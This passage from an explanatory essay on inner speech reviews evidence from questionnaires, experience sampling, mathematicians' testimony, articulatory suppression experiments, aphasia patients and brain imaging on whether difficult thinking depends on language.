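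In the memory task, participants saw five written words one after another and then typed them in order. On ordinary lists, the group with more inner speech put an average of 4.2 words in the right place, and the group with less put 3.7. Both groups did worse on lists of similar-sounding words such as "bought", "sort" and "taut". Nedergaard and Lupyan had expected these lists to cause less confusion for people with little inner speech, who might rely less on sound, but they found no clear sign of this.

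The second task showed two pictures, such as a bone and a cone, and asked whether their names rhymed. Participants had to produce both names and compare the sounds. When the names rhymed and had similar spellings, the high group was right 92% of the time and the low group 84%. When they rhymed but had different spellings, as with "drawer" and "door", the figures were 84% and 78%. The low group was slightly slower on average, but the difference was too small to be reliable.

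The two groups did equally well at the other tasks. In one, participants alternately added 3 to a number and subtracted 3 from the next. In the hardest version, no symbol or colour reminded them which operation came next. The low group was about as fast and accurate as the high group, although earlier experiments had suggested that people use inner speech to keep track. Nedergaard said that some participants instead tapped their index finger for one type of task and their middle finger for the other (quoted in University of Copenhagen, 2024).

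The last task bears on Lupyan's own label-feedback hypothesis, that words sharpen categories. Participants saw two silhouettes and judged whether they were identical. They took longer to tell two different dogs apart than to tell a dog from a cat (923 milliseconds against 843). If silent naming causes this delay, it should be smaller in people with little inner speech, but it was the same size in both groups. The hypothesis could still be true if labels act too quickly for anyone to notice, but it would then be about unconscious language rather than inner speech.

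The gap between the groups disappeared among participants who said they had spoken aloud while remembering the words or judging the rhymes. This fits the idea that speech helps and that speaking aloud works as well as speaking silently. But participants chose whether to talk, so those who did may have differed in other ways.

These results give some support to the questionnaire, since people who had merely misdescribed themselves would not be expected to do worse on the rhyme task. They are weaker evidence about people with no inner speech at all, because many in the low group reported having some. With groups of this size, the experiments could reliably detect only medium to large differences, and the researchers had not registered their predictions in advance. All four tasks were short and simple, so equal scores at adding and subtracting 3 don't show that the groups would do equally well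 at a long proof.

Lind (2025), in *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, accepts the differences in memory and rhyming as an original contribution but finds no compelling evidence that anyone lacks inner speech. Both sides had cited DES results, and Hurlburt responded in *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example* (2026). A measure is valid, roughly, if it relates to other measures as a theory predicts, and it has fidelity if it describes the experience as it was. Hurlburt argues that anendophasia is an experience and not a theoretical construct, so measures of it should be judged by their fidelity. If he is right, a lower score on a rhyming test can't establish that a person has no inner speech, however well it fits the theory.

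Mount Royal University's *Do we all have a 'little voice' in our head?* suggests that people who report no inner speech may have it without noticing, or mistake it for something else. One reason it gives is that a person who truly lacked inner speech should have serious trouble with planning, memory and self-control, as some people do after losing theirs in a stroke. This assumes that inner speech is necessary for those abilities, which is the point in dispute. A stroke can also damage much besides inner speech, and someone who has never had an inner voice has had a lifetime to develop other strategies, while a stroke patient has had little time.

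Pesci, Chauvin and colleagues, in *Resistance to Articulatory Interference in Auditory Verbal Aphantasia*, looked for unnoticed speech more directly. They compared 10 people who reported no inner voice with 14 who had a weak one and 29 with typical imagery. All judged rhymes, sometimes while tapping a foot and sometimes under articulatory suppression, which occupies the system that plans speech movements. Suppression slowed everyone down, but it reduced accuracy less in people with a weak or absent inner voice. The researchers infer that these people compare the sounds of words in a linguistic form that comes before planned movement or imagined sound. This would support Vicente and Martínez-Manrique's view that speech can occur without an inner voice. The result is preliminary, and the team has a larger study under way. The smaller drop could also mean that these people were less accurate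 to begin with.

Other tests have found no disadvantage. Pounder, Eardley and colleagues (2024), in *No clear evidence of a difference between individuals who self-report an absence*, recruited 29 people who said they could not form mental pictures, most of whom also reported very weak imagined sound. Participants read a line from a well-known song, such as "I wanna dance with somebody", and judged whether the second of two marked syllables was higher in pitch than the first. An experimenter stayed in the room to make sure nobody hummed. The 29 did no worse than 30 people with typical imagery, on this task or on one involving voices. The 29 may have used another strategy, or they may have had the imagery without being aware of it.

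However, a person can be unable to imagine sounds and still have an inner voice, or the reverse, according to a survey of 344 people by Zoé Schelp, which the University of Auckland describes in *Uncovering the secrets of the 'silent mind'* (2026). The university also says that people with silent minds remember things as well as anyone else, which conflicts with the word-list results above. Schelp's survey compared personality traits, so it can't settle that disagreement.

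### Thinking in daily life and thinking about hard problems

These figures don't measure how often people use words when a problem is difficult. Random beeps usually come while someone is eating, walking or looking at a phone. Suppose a student is awake for sixteen hours a day and spends one of them on difficult mathematics, talking to herself the whole time. Of the 18 beeps in three days, only about one would come during that work. Her DES score could be close to zero even if she used words to solve every hard problem.

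Frequent inner speech also does not show that a person reasons in words. She might have words in mind at three quarters of her beeps because she replays old arguments and has songs stuck in her head, yet do her best work in pictures. Brinthaupt and colleagues argue that people nearly always talk to themselves in response to something particular. If so, an average over random moments is a poor guide to any one activity, and researchers would need to sound the beeper while people were working on hard problems.

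The best-known accounts of wordless thinking about hard problems come from mathematicians and physicists describing their own work. The French mathematician Jacques Hadamard collected many of them in *The Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field* (1945). He asked mathematicians, most of them working in the United States, what kinds of mental images or inner words they used. Nearly all said they avoided words and even algebraic symbols, and relied on vague images. Among the exceptions, George Birkhoff pictured algebraic symbols, Norbert Wiener sometimes thought in words, and George Pólya said that the decisive idea often came with a well-chosen word or sentence.

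Hadamard described his own mental images for Euclid's proof that there is a prime number greater than 11. The proof multiplies 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 to get 2,310 and adds 1. Dividing 2,311 by any of those five primes leaves a remainder of 1, so it must either be prime or have a prime factor greater than 11. Hadamard saw the five primes as a confused mass, their product as a distant point, and 2,311 as a second point just beyond it. He then saw a place between the mass and the first point, where the new prime might lie.

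These images contain almost none of the proof. For example, two neighbouring points don't show that the division leaves a remainder. Hadamard thought the images helped him hold the whole argument in view at once, which is plausible, but the logic had to come from something else. We can't tell from his report whether it came from unnoticed language, an inner code like Fodor's, or familiarity with a proof he had known since his youth.

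Albert Einstein wrote to Hadamard that words "do not seem to play any role in my mechanism of thought". He described working with signs and more or less clear images, most visual and some muscular, and said he had to search laboriously for words later. Watson also gave muscles a role in thought, and counted shrugs and finger movements as thinking.

Letters like this have the weaknesses of testimony that both Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel worry about. The writers were generalising from memory about years of work, and nobody questioned them about a particular moment. Hadamard strongly disagreed with the scholar Max Müller, who held that thought without words is impossible, and this may have influenced what Hadamard asked and which replies impressed him. Successful mathematicians are also an unusual group. And even if the writers experienced no words, they may still have been using language without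 noticing it.

The testimony is still evidence against the claim that everyone who thinks hard is aware of thinking in words. It is much weaker evidence that hard thinking needs no written steps. Hadamard's mathematicians could write down pages of symbols and return to them later, so even those who thought without words may have relied on written work.

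## Experiments that block inner speech

Someone who silently says "now subtract" during a task may need the words to remember what to do next, or she may be commenting on a decision she has already made. We can't tell which from her own description. Psychologists try to find out by blocking inner speech and seeing whether she gets worse at the task. They usually use articulatory suppression, in which she keeps repeating a word such as "the" aloud while she works. This should leave little room for inner speech, because it's hard to silently say something else at the same time.

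### What repeating a word blocks

The method comes from research on working memory. In 1974 the British psychologists Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed that working memory has three parts: a central executive that directs attention, a visuospatial sketchpad that holds images and locations, and a phonological loop that holds speech sounds. The loop consists of a store, where sounds soon fade, and the silent rehearsal that refreshes them. Spoken words enter the store directly, while written words and pictures enter only if rehearsal first turns them into sounds.

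Suppression should stop rehearsal without emptying the store, and the evidence fits this well. *Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks* (De Livio, Gervasi and colleagues, 2026) reports that under suppression, people who read a list usually stop confusing its similar-sounding words, but people who hear it often still confuse them. In Ritchie and colleagues' analysis of 16 experiments, described in *Differences in Verbal and Visuospatial Forward and Backward Order Recall*, suppression severely impaired recall, while hearing irrelevant speech had little effect.

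So a participant who is repeating "the" still has most of her language. She can understand an instruction and keep a fading memory of how it sounded. She has mainly lost the ability to keep saying it to herself.

### Why participants also tap a foot

Doing two things at once is harder than doing one, even when neither involves words. In good experiments, suppression is therefore compared with a second task that needs no words, such as tapping a foot to a steady beat, to see whether suppression impairs performance more.

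Suppose a participant solves a list of sums that alternate between addition and subtraction, and takes 200 milliseconds longer per sum than on lists with only one operation. This difference is her switching cost. It rises to 230 ms when she taps her foot and to 350 ms when she repeats "the". (These figures are invented.) The specifically verbal part of the cost is

(350 − 200) − (230 − 200) = 120 ms.

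The 200 ms cancels out, so the result is the gap between suppression and tapping. It therefore depends on whether tapping was a fair comparison. If a more demanding wordless task would have raised the figure to 290 ms, the verbal part would be only 60 ms, and the other 60 ms would come from the general strain of doing two things at once.

### Switching between tasks

Outside memory for words, suppression has had some of its clearest effects on switching between two simple tasks. Emerson and Miyake (2003), in *The role of inner speech in task switching*, ran four experiments using arithmetic and a foot-tapping control. Suppression sharply increased the extra time participants needed when switching. They then varied the difficulty of the tasks, the number of tasks and the cues for what to do next. Only the cues changed the size of the effect, which was smaller when the page clearly showed which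 operation came next.

This pattern suggests that participants used inner speech as a reminder. If suppression had mainly interfered by taking up their attention, it should have hurt performance more when the sums were harder, but it didn't.

Miyake, Emerson and colleagues (2004), in *Inner speech as a retrieval aid for task goals*, tested the idea with tasks in random order, so participants could not keep track by reciting a sequence. Before each item, a cue indicated which judgement to make, using either a whole word, such as SHAPE, or a single letter, such as S. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough report that suppression raised the switching cost only with the single letters. Participants apparently used inner speech to fill in the rest of the word, and did not need it when the whole word was on the screen.

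It is less clear that inner speech helps with the act of switching. A person might take 800 ms per item when doing only one task. In a block that mixes two tasks, she might take 950 ms when the task repeats and 1,050 ms when it changes. The extra 150 ms on repeats is the mixing cost, and the further 100 ms on changes is the switching cost in a narrower sense. On a strictly alternating list every item is a switch, so the two can't be told apart. *Developmental changes in using verbal self-cueing in task-switching situations* reports that most studies find that suppression increases the mixing cost but not the narrower switching cost. This would make sense if people use words to keep two sets of instructions ready but switch between them by some other means.

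Without inner speech as a reminder, people can make errors as well as slow down. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people sort cards by a rule they have to work out, such as matching the colours, and the rule then changes without warning. Dunbar and Sussman had healthy participants do this under suppression or while listening for tones. *The influence of articulatory suppression on the control of implicit sequence knowledge* reports that only the suppression group stuck to the old rule more often after the first change.

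Researchers can also look for inner speech without blocking it. *Inner speech sustains predictable task switching* (2016) describes experiments that measured electrical activity in muscles at the larynx while participants switched between mathematical tasks. It concludes that inner speech supports switching when the order of the tasks is predictable. Participants had no second task to distract them, so this usefully supports the suppression results, although muscle activity can't show that inner speech helped them switch.

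Nedergaard and Lupyan found no such difficulty in people who report little inner speech, but those people may have spent years developing other reminders, while a participant told to keep repeating "the" has only a few minutes to find a substitute.

### Planning several moves ahead

Planning seems a better test of hard thinking than remembering whether to add or subtract. Psychologists usually study it with the Tower of London, a puzzle in which the player moves rings one at a time between pegs to match a target arrangement. A good player works out the whole sequence before moving a ring, because a wrong early move may have to be undone.

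Alderson-Day and Fernyhough describe an experiment in which children did the puzzle normally, while tapping a foot, and under suppression. They solved fewer problems under suppression than in the other two conditions. The children who talked aloud to themselves most in the normal condition got worse by the most under suppression, but only when the experimenters had told them to plan ahead. This supports Vygotsky's view that children use speech to plan, not merely to accompany what they are doing.

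The results for adults are less consistent. In one experiment, adults under suppression needed more moves to solve a tower puzzle. In an earlier one, suppression had no effect, and the same researchers found that success depended more on visual and spatial memory than on verbal memory. In another study, participants ran errands in a virtual building and had to change their plans partway through. Suppression did not impair their performance, but generating random numbers did, as did a task that required them to work out where sounds were coming from.

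One explanation is that children use words to make up for a weaker visual memory. An adult who can picture the rings three moves from now gains little by describing them. Tower puzzles may also be a poor guide to planning in general, because they involve planning movements in space. Someone planning a difficult conversation might depend on words much more, but these experiments can't show that.

### Exact numbers and imaginary beads

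People can estimate quantities without counting, but their errors grow with the quantity, so fourteen nuts are harder to tell from fifteen than four are from five. The Pirahã, an Amazonian people who have no words for exact numbers, can match objects one to one, but they make errors on harder matching tasks, and the pattern of errors suggests that they are estimating. In *Verbal interference suppresses exact numerical representation*, Frank, Fedorenko and colleagues (2012) gave similar tasks to English speakers while a second task occupied their capacity for language, and found that they relied on estimation too.

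Follow-up experiments showed that interference impaired performance mainly while participants were taking in the quantity, when they would normally count. Frank and colleagues also adjusted the competing tasks for each participant so that the nonverbal ones were as demanding as the verbal one, and only the verbal one had the effect. This is stronger evidence than a simple comparison with foot tapping, where the two tasks could differ in difficulty.

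Frank and colleagues argue that number words are an additional tool for taking in, storing and working with exact amounts, and that people who have these words can still estimate without them. An English speaker who can't use the words estimates instead. The researchers did not conclude that speakers of English and Pirahã have different senses of quantity.

The mental abacus shows that the additional tool doesn't have to be made of words. Frank and Barner (2012), in *Representing exact number visually using mental abacus*, studied children in India who had learned to calculate on an imagined abacus, and asked how the image could fit into visual memory, which holds only a few objects at a time. A common type of abacus has five beads in each column, so a three-digit number takes fifteen beads, far too many to remember one by one. The results suggest that users store each column, along with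 its arrangement of beads, as a single unit, so a three-digit number takes only three units.

Verbal interference badly disrupts calculation in college students with no abacus training. Frank and Barner found that it disrupted trained abacus users much less, and that their calculations suffered more when they had to make competing movements with their hands. Similarly, in a 1983 experiment by Hatano and Osawa, abacus experts forgot more digits if they did a visual and spatial task before recalling them than if they answered factual questions. People without the training forgot more after answering the questions.

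Mental abacus calculation is the best evidence in the suppression literature that people can do long, exact, step-by-step calculations without saying the steps to themselves. Experts who imagine the beads are faster than people who use words. But the method works because an abacus is already a notation, with fixed positions for units and tens and fixed rules for carrying, so the children who learned it replaced one system of symbols with another.

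Physical objects can also take over some of the work of inner speech, as Vallée-Tourangeau, Sirota and Vallée-Tourangeau found with adults doing long sums. Participants either kept their hands still or moved numbered tokens around, and in some trials they also repeated "the" to suppress inner speech. Suppression hurt performance more when their hands were still, presumably because moving the tokens left them less to remember. This is close to what Clark's view of words as tools predicts, since the tokens partly compensated for the loss of inner speech. However, the reported comparison did not include a wordless second task, so some of the benefit may have come from the tokens making the whole job less tiring.

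### Logical reasoning

Reasoning about sentences might seem the most likely kind to need inner speech. Given the rule "if the letter is A, the number is 3", almost everyone who is told that the letter is A concludes that the number is 3, a step logicians call modus ponens. It is harder to conclude that the letter is not A after being told that the number is not 3, a step called modus tollens.

Toms, Morris and Ward (1993), in *Working-memory and conditional reasoning*, had people judge inferences from "if" sentences while doing a second task. Suppressing inner speech, tapping, and following a moving target had no effect on their reasoning, although the researchers had already shown that following the target impaired memory for locations. Keeping a set of items in mind did interfere, but only with modus tollens. Toms and colleagues concluded that this reasoning depends on general attention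 and some abstract form of memory, not on speech sounds or mental pictures.

The content of the problem matters too. *Conditional reasoning with a spatial content requires visuo-spatial working memory* describes an experiment in which 42 people solved problems about spatial and other relations, sometimes while tapping out a pattern on a grid. The tapping interfered with the spatial problems but, again, not with the others. People seem to use mental pictures to reason about where things are, even though the problem is given as a sentence.

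The results for syllogisms are more mixed. A typical syllogism states that all the bakers are climbers and that no climbers are drivers, and the reasoner has to say what follows about bakers and drivers. In 1993, Gilhooly and colleagues showed people both sentences at once and found that the task made little demand on the phonological loop. In a later experiment, reported in *Syllogistic reasoning tasks and working memory*, people saw the sentences one after the other, and the task placed a marked load on the loop and also drew on visual memory.

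The logic was the same in both experiments, so the extra load probably came from having to remember the first sentence after it had disappeared, which people don't need to do when the sentences stay on the page. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough report the reviewers' general finding that verbal interference harms this kind of reasoning no more than spatial interference does. Suppression also didn't slow people down on puzzles where they had to choose the missing figure in a grid of shapes, but counting backwards, which requires more attention, slowed them down.

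These results give surprisingly good support to the view that people can reason logically without inner speech, but they involve only one or two inferences at a time. A mathematician working through a proof in her head has to keep dozens of intermediate results in order, and the syllogism experiments suggest that inner speech begins to matter when people have to store such results. The "if" problems therefore don't show that she would manage the proof equally well while repeating "the".

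### Finding the right corner

To support his theory that language links mental systems, Carruthers relied on an experiment that used a stronger form of interference. Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues (1999) showed adults an object hidden in a corner of a small rectangular room with one coloured wall. The adults turned around with their eyes covered until they were disoriented, then looked for the object. Normally they used the shape of the room and the coloured wall together to find the correct corner.

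In the main condition they also had to repeat a recorded passage word for word as they heard it, a task called verbal shadowing. They then behaved much like Cheng's rats, dividing their searches between the correct corner and the one diagonally opposite, which has the same shape. Clapping back a rhythm did not have this effect. Shadowing involves both listening to sentences and producing them, so it occupies far more of the language system than repeating one word does. It is therefore a better test of Carruthers's theory, which doesn't require any inner voice, but a fair control task is harder to find.

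In 2008 Kristin Ratliff and Nora Newcombe challenged the result with three studies. They replicated the original finding when participants had to work out the task as they went along. When the experimenters explained the task clearly beforehand, participants used the coloured wall despite the shadowing. A demanding spatial task interfered with using the wall at least as much as shadowing did. In a larger room, neither task stopped people from using it.

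A defender of Carruthers could say that clear instructions let participants put the solution into words before the shadowing began. That might explain one of the three findings, but it doesn't explain the result in the larger room, or why a spatial task would be so disruptive if combining the information depends on language. Ratliff and Newcombe concluded that it does not. They proposed that people rely on shape or colour depending on how noticeable and reliable each is, and a coloured wall is a better landmark when it is farther away. Their explanation is more convincing on the evidence from these rooms, though words may still have helped some participants notice that the wall was worth remembering.

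### The overall pattern

Nedergaard, Wallentin and Lupyan reviewed 101 studies that included a control task in *Verbal Interference Paradigms* (2023). They found that language probably helps people remember and sort things that have obvious names, remind themselves what they are supposed to be doing, and keep track of intermediate results during mental arithmetic. They found less evidence that it helps people combine information from different senses, reason about detailed or hard-to-name images, or work out what others believe.

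Inner speech helps with sorting in the way Lupyan's own theory predicts. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough describe an experiment in which repeating numbers made people worse at classifying pictures by one feature, such as colour, while ignoring others, such as shape. Research on reasoning about beliefs has been less consistent. In one experiment, shadowing made adults worse at predicting what someone with a mistaken belief would do, but tapping a rhythm didn't. In a later one, shadowing also interfered with reasoning about people's goals and about mechanical causes, so the original effect may have had little to do with beliefs in particular.

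Across these studies, inner speech seems to help mainly with holding and retrieving information that people might otherwise forget, and seems much less likely to be the process that draws conclusions. This favours Clark's account over Watson's. It is also compatible with Fodor's account, since he can treat inner speech as a memory aid for thoughts in another code.

### Language that suppression may miss

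The results that favour wordless thought depend on how thoroughly suppression blocks language. De Livio and colleagues note that condensed inner speech is less closely tied to articulation, and that on one view all inner speech stops before articulation. If a participant can choose and order words without preparing to pronounce them, saying "the" may leave her verbal reasoning largely intact. Toms and colleagues' "abstract" form of memory could then be either English without the sound or a code like Fodor's, and their experiment can't distinguish the two.

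Results that favour a role for language have the opposite weakness, because suppression may remove too much. *Language and Thought in the Motion Domain* compares the problem to driving while using a phone, which can impair drivers as badly as alcohol, even when the phone is hands-free. The discussion concerns experiments on whether speakers of different languages think differently about movement. If such a difference disappears under verbal interference, participants may have been silently describing the scenes until the interference stopped them. Or the interference may have disrupted other abilities they needed for the task. Gerwien, von Stutterheim and Rummel (2022) made the question the title of a paper, *What is the interference in "verbal interference"?*

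Differences in method make the problem worse. De Livio and colleagues examined 147 recent studies, in which participants repeated "the", "California", nonsense such as "BABATAKA", or the number 753. Some spoke aloud, and others only mouthed the words or repeated them silently, in which case the experimenter can't tell whether they are doing it. Remembering a three-digit number takes more effort than saying "la", and repeating something twice a second takes more effort than repeating it once a second. Most researchers didn't explain their choice. Two experiments that appear to disagree about planning or logic may therefore have blocked inner speech or taxed attention to different degrees.

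The timing of the block also matters. In *Articulatory suppression during instruction encoding impedes performance in choice reaction time tasks* (van 't Wout and Jarrold, 2022), 96 people learned new tasks, each with six arbitrary rules about which response went with which picture. While studying the rules, participants repeated words, tapped a foot or did nothing extra. Those who had repeated words did worse when they later carried out the task, even though they could then talk to themselves. An experiment that blocked inner speech only during the task would not have detected its contribution to learning the rules.

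Adults learned most of what they bring to an experiment years earlier, in circumstances no laboratory can recreate. Someone who reasons correctly about "if" sentences while repeating the word "the" may have learned how from teachers' explanations and practised in words until the steps became automatic. Similarly, the abacus users can calculate with little help from inner speech, but an instructor first had to tell them what the beads stood for.

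## Reasoning in people with aphasia, and brain imaging

A person who keeps repeating "the" can still follow a sentence, but many people with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, can't. If difficult thinking depends on language, they should be much worse at such thinking. Researchers can also test this with brain scans, by finding the areas that handle language in a healthy person and checking whether those areas become more active when she reasons.

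### Causes and other minds

In 2000 Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal described S.A., a retired police officer with severe damage to the language areas on the left side of his brain. Adams (2020) describes their tests in *Global aphasia and the language of thought*. S.A. showed no sign of being able to form a statement in speech or writing. He could only guess whether "the man killed the lion" matched a picture of a man killing a lion or a lion killing a man.

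Varley and Siegal tested his reasoning about causes by showing him an event, such as a car crashed into a tree, and asking him to point to its likely cause. The choices in this case were an alcoholic drink, a helicopter and an axe. He also scored at the 84th percentile on a standard test in which people arrange drawings into a story.

His understanding of other minds was harder to test, because he first had to understand the question. The researchers showed him a card with the word "think" in a thought bubble while he guessed how many balls were in a bag, then a card with the word "really" while he counted them. After this training, they showed him containers with something unexpected inside, such as a pillbox full of buttons, and asked what another person would think was in them. He had some difficulty but scored well above chance.

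A later patient, M.R., who also could not tell who had killed whom, answered all five questions of this kind correctly. *Intact first- and second-order false belief reasoning in a patient* (Apperly, Samson and colleagues, 2006) reports that P.H., whose grammar was severely impaired, performed almost perfectly on the simpler tests of false belief. In *Communicating without a functioning language system* (Willems, Benn and colleagues, 2011), four patients played a game in which one player moves a token on a grid to show another player where to put theirs. Adams reports that one of them, S.T., succeeded about 80% of the time in either role.

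### Arithmetic

Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, gave arithmetic problems to three men with severe aphasia, S.A., S.O. and P.R. S.O. had been a university professor with advanced mathematical training. S.A. and P.R. each had about ten years of schooling or more.

| Test | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding spoken sentences like "the man killed the lion" (out of 100; guessing gives 50) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
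| Naming pictures aloud (out of 60) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Addition (out of 20) | 19 | 16 | 20 |
| Subtraction (out of 20) | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Multiplication (out of 20) | 19 | 13 | 17 |
| Division (out of 20) | 19 | 11 | 16 |
| Adding and subtracting fractions (out of 30) | 27 | 27 | 20 |
| Problems with brackets (out of 64) | 45 | 52 | 43 |

Some of the problems resembled the sentences the men could not understand. The order of the numbers matters in 59 − 13 and 13 − 59, just as the order of nouns matters in "the man killed the lion". All three men usually got both kinds of subtraction right. Brackets place one calculation inside another, much as a sentence can contain a clause. Someone who ignores the brackets in 36 ÷ (3 × 2) and works from left to right gets 24 instead of 6. Together, the men made this kind of mistake only seven times in 192 problems.

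The patients don't seem to have been translating the sums into number words. S.A. matched spoken numbers between 20 and 100 to the right digits less than half the time, and S.O. could rarely write the word for a number of counters. Both made no errors when they used digits instead. Varley and colleagues concluded that adults can calculate without the grammar or vocabulary of a natural language.

However, all the problems were written in digits, and the men could record intermediate steps on paper. Like the mental abacus, digits are a notation with fixed rules that people can use without words. These results are strong evidence that exact calculation doesn't need grammar, but they don't show that the men could have done long sums without written symbols.

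### Patients who have trouble reasoning

Juliana Baldo and her colleagues in California reached a less favourable conclusion by testing much larger groups. In 2005 they gave 41 stroke patients the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the sorting rule changes without warning. Patients with worse language, and especially worse comprehension, did worse at sorting. Their language scores did not correlate with how well they copied patterns with coloured blocks, which suggests that the problem was not a general mental decline.

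A second study used Raven's matrices, a test in which people choose the missing piece of a pattern. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough report that among 107 patients with strokes on the left side of the brain, those with aphasia did worse, particularly when they had to work out how the parts of the pattern were related instead of matching shapes.

Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, repeated the card-sorting test with 81 patients who had had left-hemisphere strokes. Those with aphasia completed an average of 2.6 of the six sorts, and those without it completed 4.4. The seven patients in the groups with the worst comprehension completed at most one. Six of them did complete one, so they probably had not simply misunderstood the instructions.

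Another result in the same paper is weaker than it first appears. On the story-arranging test that S.A. had done well on, 37 patients with aphasia scored 35% and 23 without it scored 61%. On a test of spotting what is missing from a picture, which takes less reasoning, the scores were 49% and 69%. After adjusting for age, education, time since the stroke and the size of the damaged area, Baldo and colleagues found a statistically reliable gap only on the story test, but that doesn't show that the two gaps differ in size. More of the patients with aphasia were also clearly impaired on the picture test (19%) than on the story test (14%).

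### Damage to neighbouring areas

The standard reply to Baldo is that strokes often damage several systems at once. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought* that some areas involved in reasoning lie close to the language areas, so one stroke can damage both. A patient might therefore lose both language and the ability to sort cards even if sorting cards doesn't depend on language.

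The patients with aphasia in the card-sorting study had much larger areas of damage, averaging 126 cubic centimetres compared with 35 for the other patients. Baldo and colleagues adjusted for this, but damage of the same size can affect different systems. They acknowledge that separate but overlapping networks could explain their findings.

Degenerative disease can also impair both language and arithmetic without one impairment causing the other. *Numerical Cognition in Neurodegenerative Disorders* describes a study by Macoir and colleagues of 14 people with a form of aphasia that gradually worsens. Calculation was their weakest number skill, and their overall difficulty with numbers remained after the researchers adjusted for their language scores. *Beyond language*, the report of the study, links this pattern to number processes in the parietal lobe.

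A few patients who reason well can tell us more about whether reasoning requires language than many who reason badly. If someone can do algebra without language, language isn't necessary for algebra, whereas someone who can't do it may have lost other abilities as well. But this argument depends on how much language the successful patients had lost.

Baldo and colleagues argue that S.A., S.O. and P.R. had kept a good deal of their language. Each matched at least 60 of 66 spoken words to the right picture. S.O. also correctly judged whether written sentences were grammatical 35 times out of 40. Patients with severe Wernicke's aphasia, by contrast, may be unable to understand single words or produce meaningful speech. In Baldo's sample, no patient with such severe problems did well at card sorting, though many with poor grammar did. P.H., who was good at understanding false beliefs, was also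 severely impaired on tests that included card sorting.

This objection is convincing when applied to single words. S.A. and the other successful patients show that people can reason without being able to use grammar, which is a serious problem for any theory that thought consists of English sentences. They are much weaker evidence that people can reason without word meanings. It would be valuable to find someone who could no longer understand single words but could still solve difficult new problems, though such a person might be almost impossible to test.

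### Logical puzzles

Kean and colleagues tested two men with severe aphasia on harder problems. In one task, each man saw one list of numbers change into another, such as 1, 2, 3 into 3, 2, 1, and had to work out the rule. He could test his guess on further lists. One man, S.A., found 19 of 25 rules, and the other, G.S., found 39 of 40. Neither differed reliably from people without brain damage.

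The men also chose the missing pieces of patterns in a test much like the one Baldo's patients had struggled with. S.A., aged 78, got 25 of 30 right, and G.S., aged 50, got 26. Both scores were well above average for their ages. Neither man could reliably work out who did what in a sentence like "The diver splashed the dolphin".

G.S. used sketches to show the rules he had found, including one for reversing the numbers. The sketches let another person check his reasoning even though he could not explain it in sentences.

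S.A. appears to be the same man Varley had tested more than twenty years earlier. His initials, age and cause of aphasia (a rare infection around the brain) all match, and Varley is one of the authors. If so, much of the evidence about causes, arithmetic and logic comes from one unusually able person. One case is enough to show that a person can reason without grammar, but it makes it hard to know how many people could. Kean and colleagues say they tested only two people because such profound loss of language is rare.

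### Finding the language network

The language network is the set of brain areas that respond selectively to language, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, describe how researchers find these areas. A person reads ordinary sentences and strings of made-up words, such as "blunker" and "stowlaf", in an MRI scanner, which detects changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity. The areas that respond more to the sentences make up that person's language network.

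These areas are active when people listen to speech, read or watch sign language, and when they speak or write. They respond more to lists of real words than to lists of made-up words, and more still to sentences. This suggests that they handle both the meanings of words and the way words combine.

The researchers then measure the same areas while the participant does another task, such as arithmetic. They do this separately for each person because the exact location of the network varies. If one person's language area is where another's arithmetic area is, averaging their scans could make it look as though one area did both jobs.

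The method depends on the comparison used to define the language network. Some neuroscientists object that subtracting one condition from another and averaging the results misses much of the brain's processing of natural language, which they think is spread widely across the brain. If they are right, low activity in the language network doesn't mean that language plays no part. Aphasia provides some independent support for the usual definition, because widespread damage to the network can destroy people's ability to use language.

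### Logic and mathematics in the scanner

In 2009 Monti and colleagues compared brain responses during two tasks. In the logic task, people judged whether a conclusion followed logically from a premise. In the language task, they judged whether two sentences described the same people in the same roles. Some areas near the traditional language regions responded more to the language task, while other areas responded more to the logic task. Kean and colleagues consider this only partial evidence that language and logic are separate in the brain, because the language task also engages areas that respond to mental effort in general.

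Kean and colleagues first located each person's language network. According to Dolan (2026), in *Neuroscientists demonstrate that logical reasoning does not require language*, they scanned 29 healthy adults. The language network responded slightly more when people had to discover a rule for changing a list of numbers than when they applied a rule they already knew. The difference in its response between reading sentences and reading made-up words was more than four times as large.

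For deductive logic, the researchers compared modus ponens with modus tollens, the harder of the two inferences from "if" sentences. People were slower and less accurate on the harder inferences. Their language network was no more active during these inferences, but several frontal and parietal areas outside it were more active.

The network did respond strongly to both kinds of problem, since people had to read them. It responded about as strongly to ordinary sentences of similar length that required no logic. So if it was also helping with the logic in both cases, and the subtraction removed its contribution, that contribution was probably small. Kean and colleagues accept that the scanner could miss brief activity in the network.

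Similarly, Fedorenko and colleagues report that arithmetic and algebra produce no response in the language network. Both engage the multiple demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas on both sides of the brain that become active during many kinds of difficult task. Kean and colleagues cite evidence that damage to this network is associated with lower fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The network is therefore a good candidate for one of the systems that a stroke might damage along with language.

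Causal reasoning may be separate from language even when people read about the causes. In *Animacy semantic network supports causal inferences about illness*, people read pairs of sentences, and some pairs suggested that one event caused another. Their language network responded more to the pairs without a causal link. The researchers think these pairs may have been harder to understand.

### Reading computer code

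Computer code is a useful test because it resembles language more than a grid of shapes does. It has words, a grammar and statements nested inside other statements. In *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions* (Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues, 2020), 24 people read short Python programs and predicted their output. Another 19 people read programs in ScratchJr, a picture-based language for young children. Each person also solved problems that described the same kinds of operations in English.

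The comparison with English matters because reading a program takes two steps. If a program adds up the first three numbers in a list, the reader has to understand the code and then do the addition. The English version requires the same addition, so any extra brain response to the code probably comes from understanding the code.

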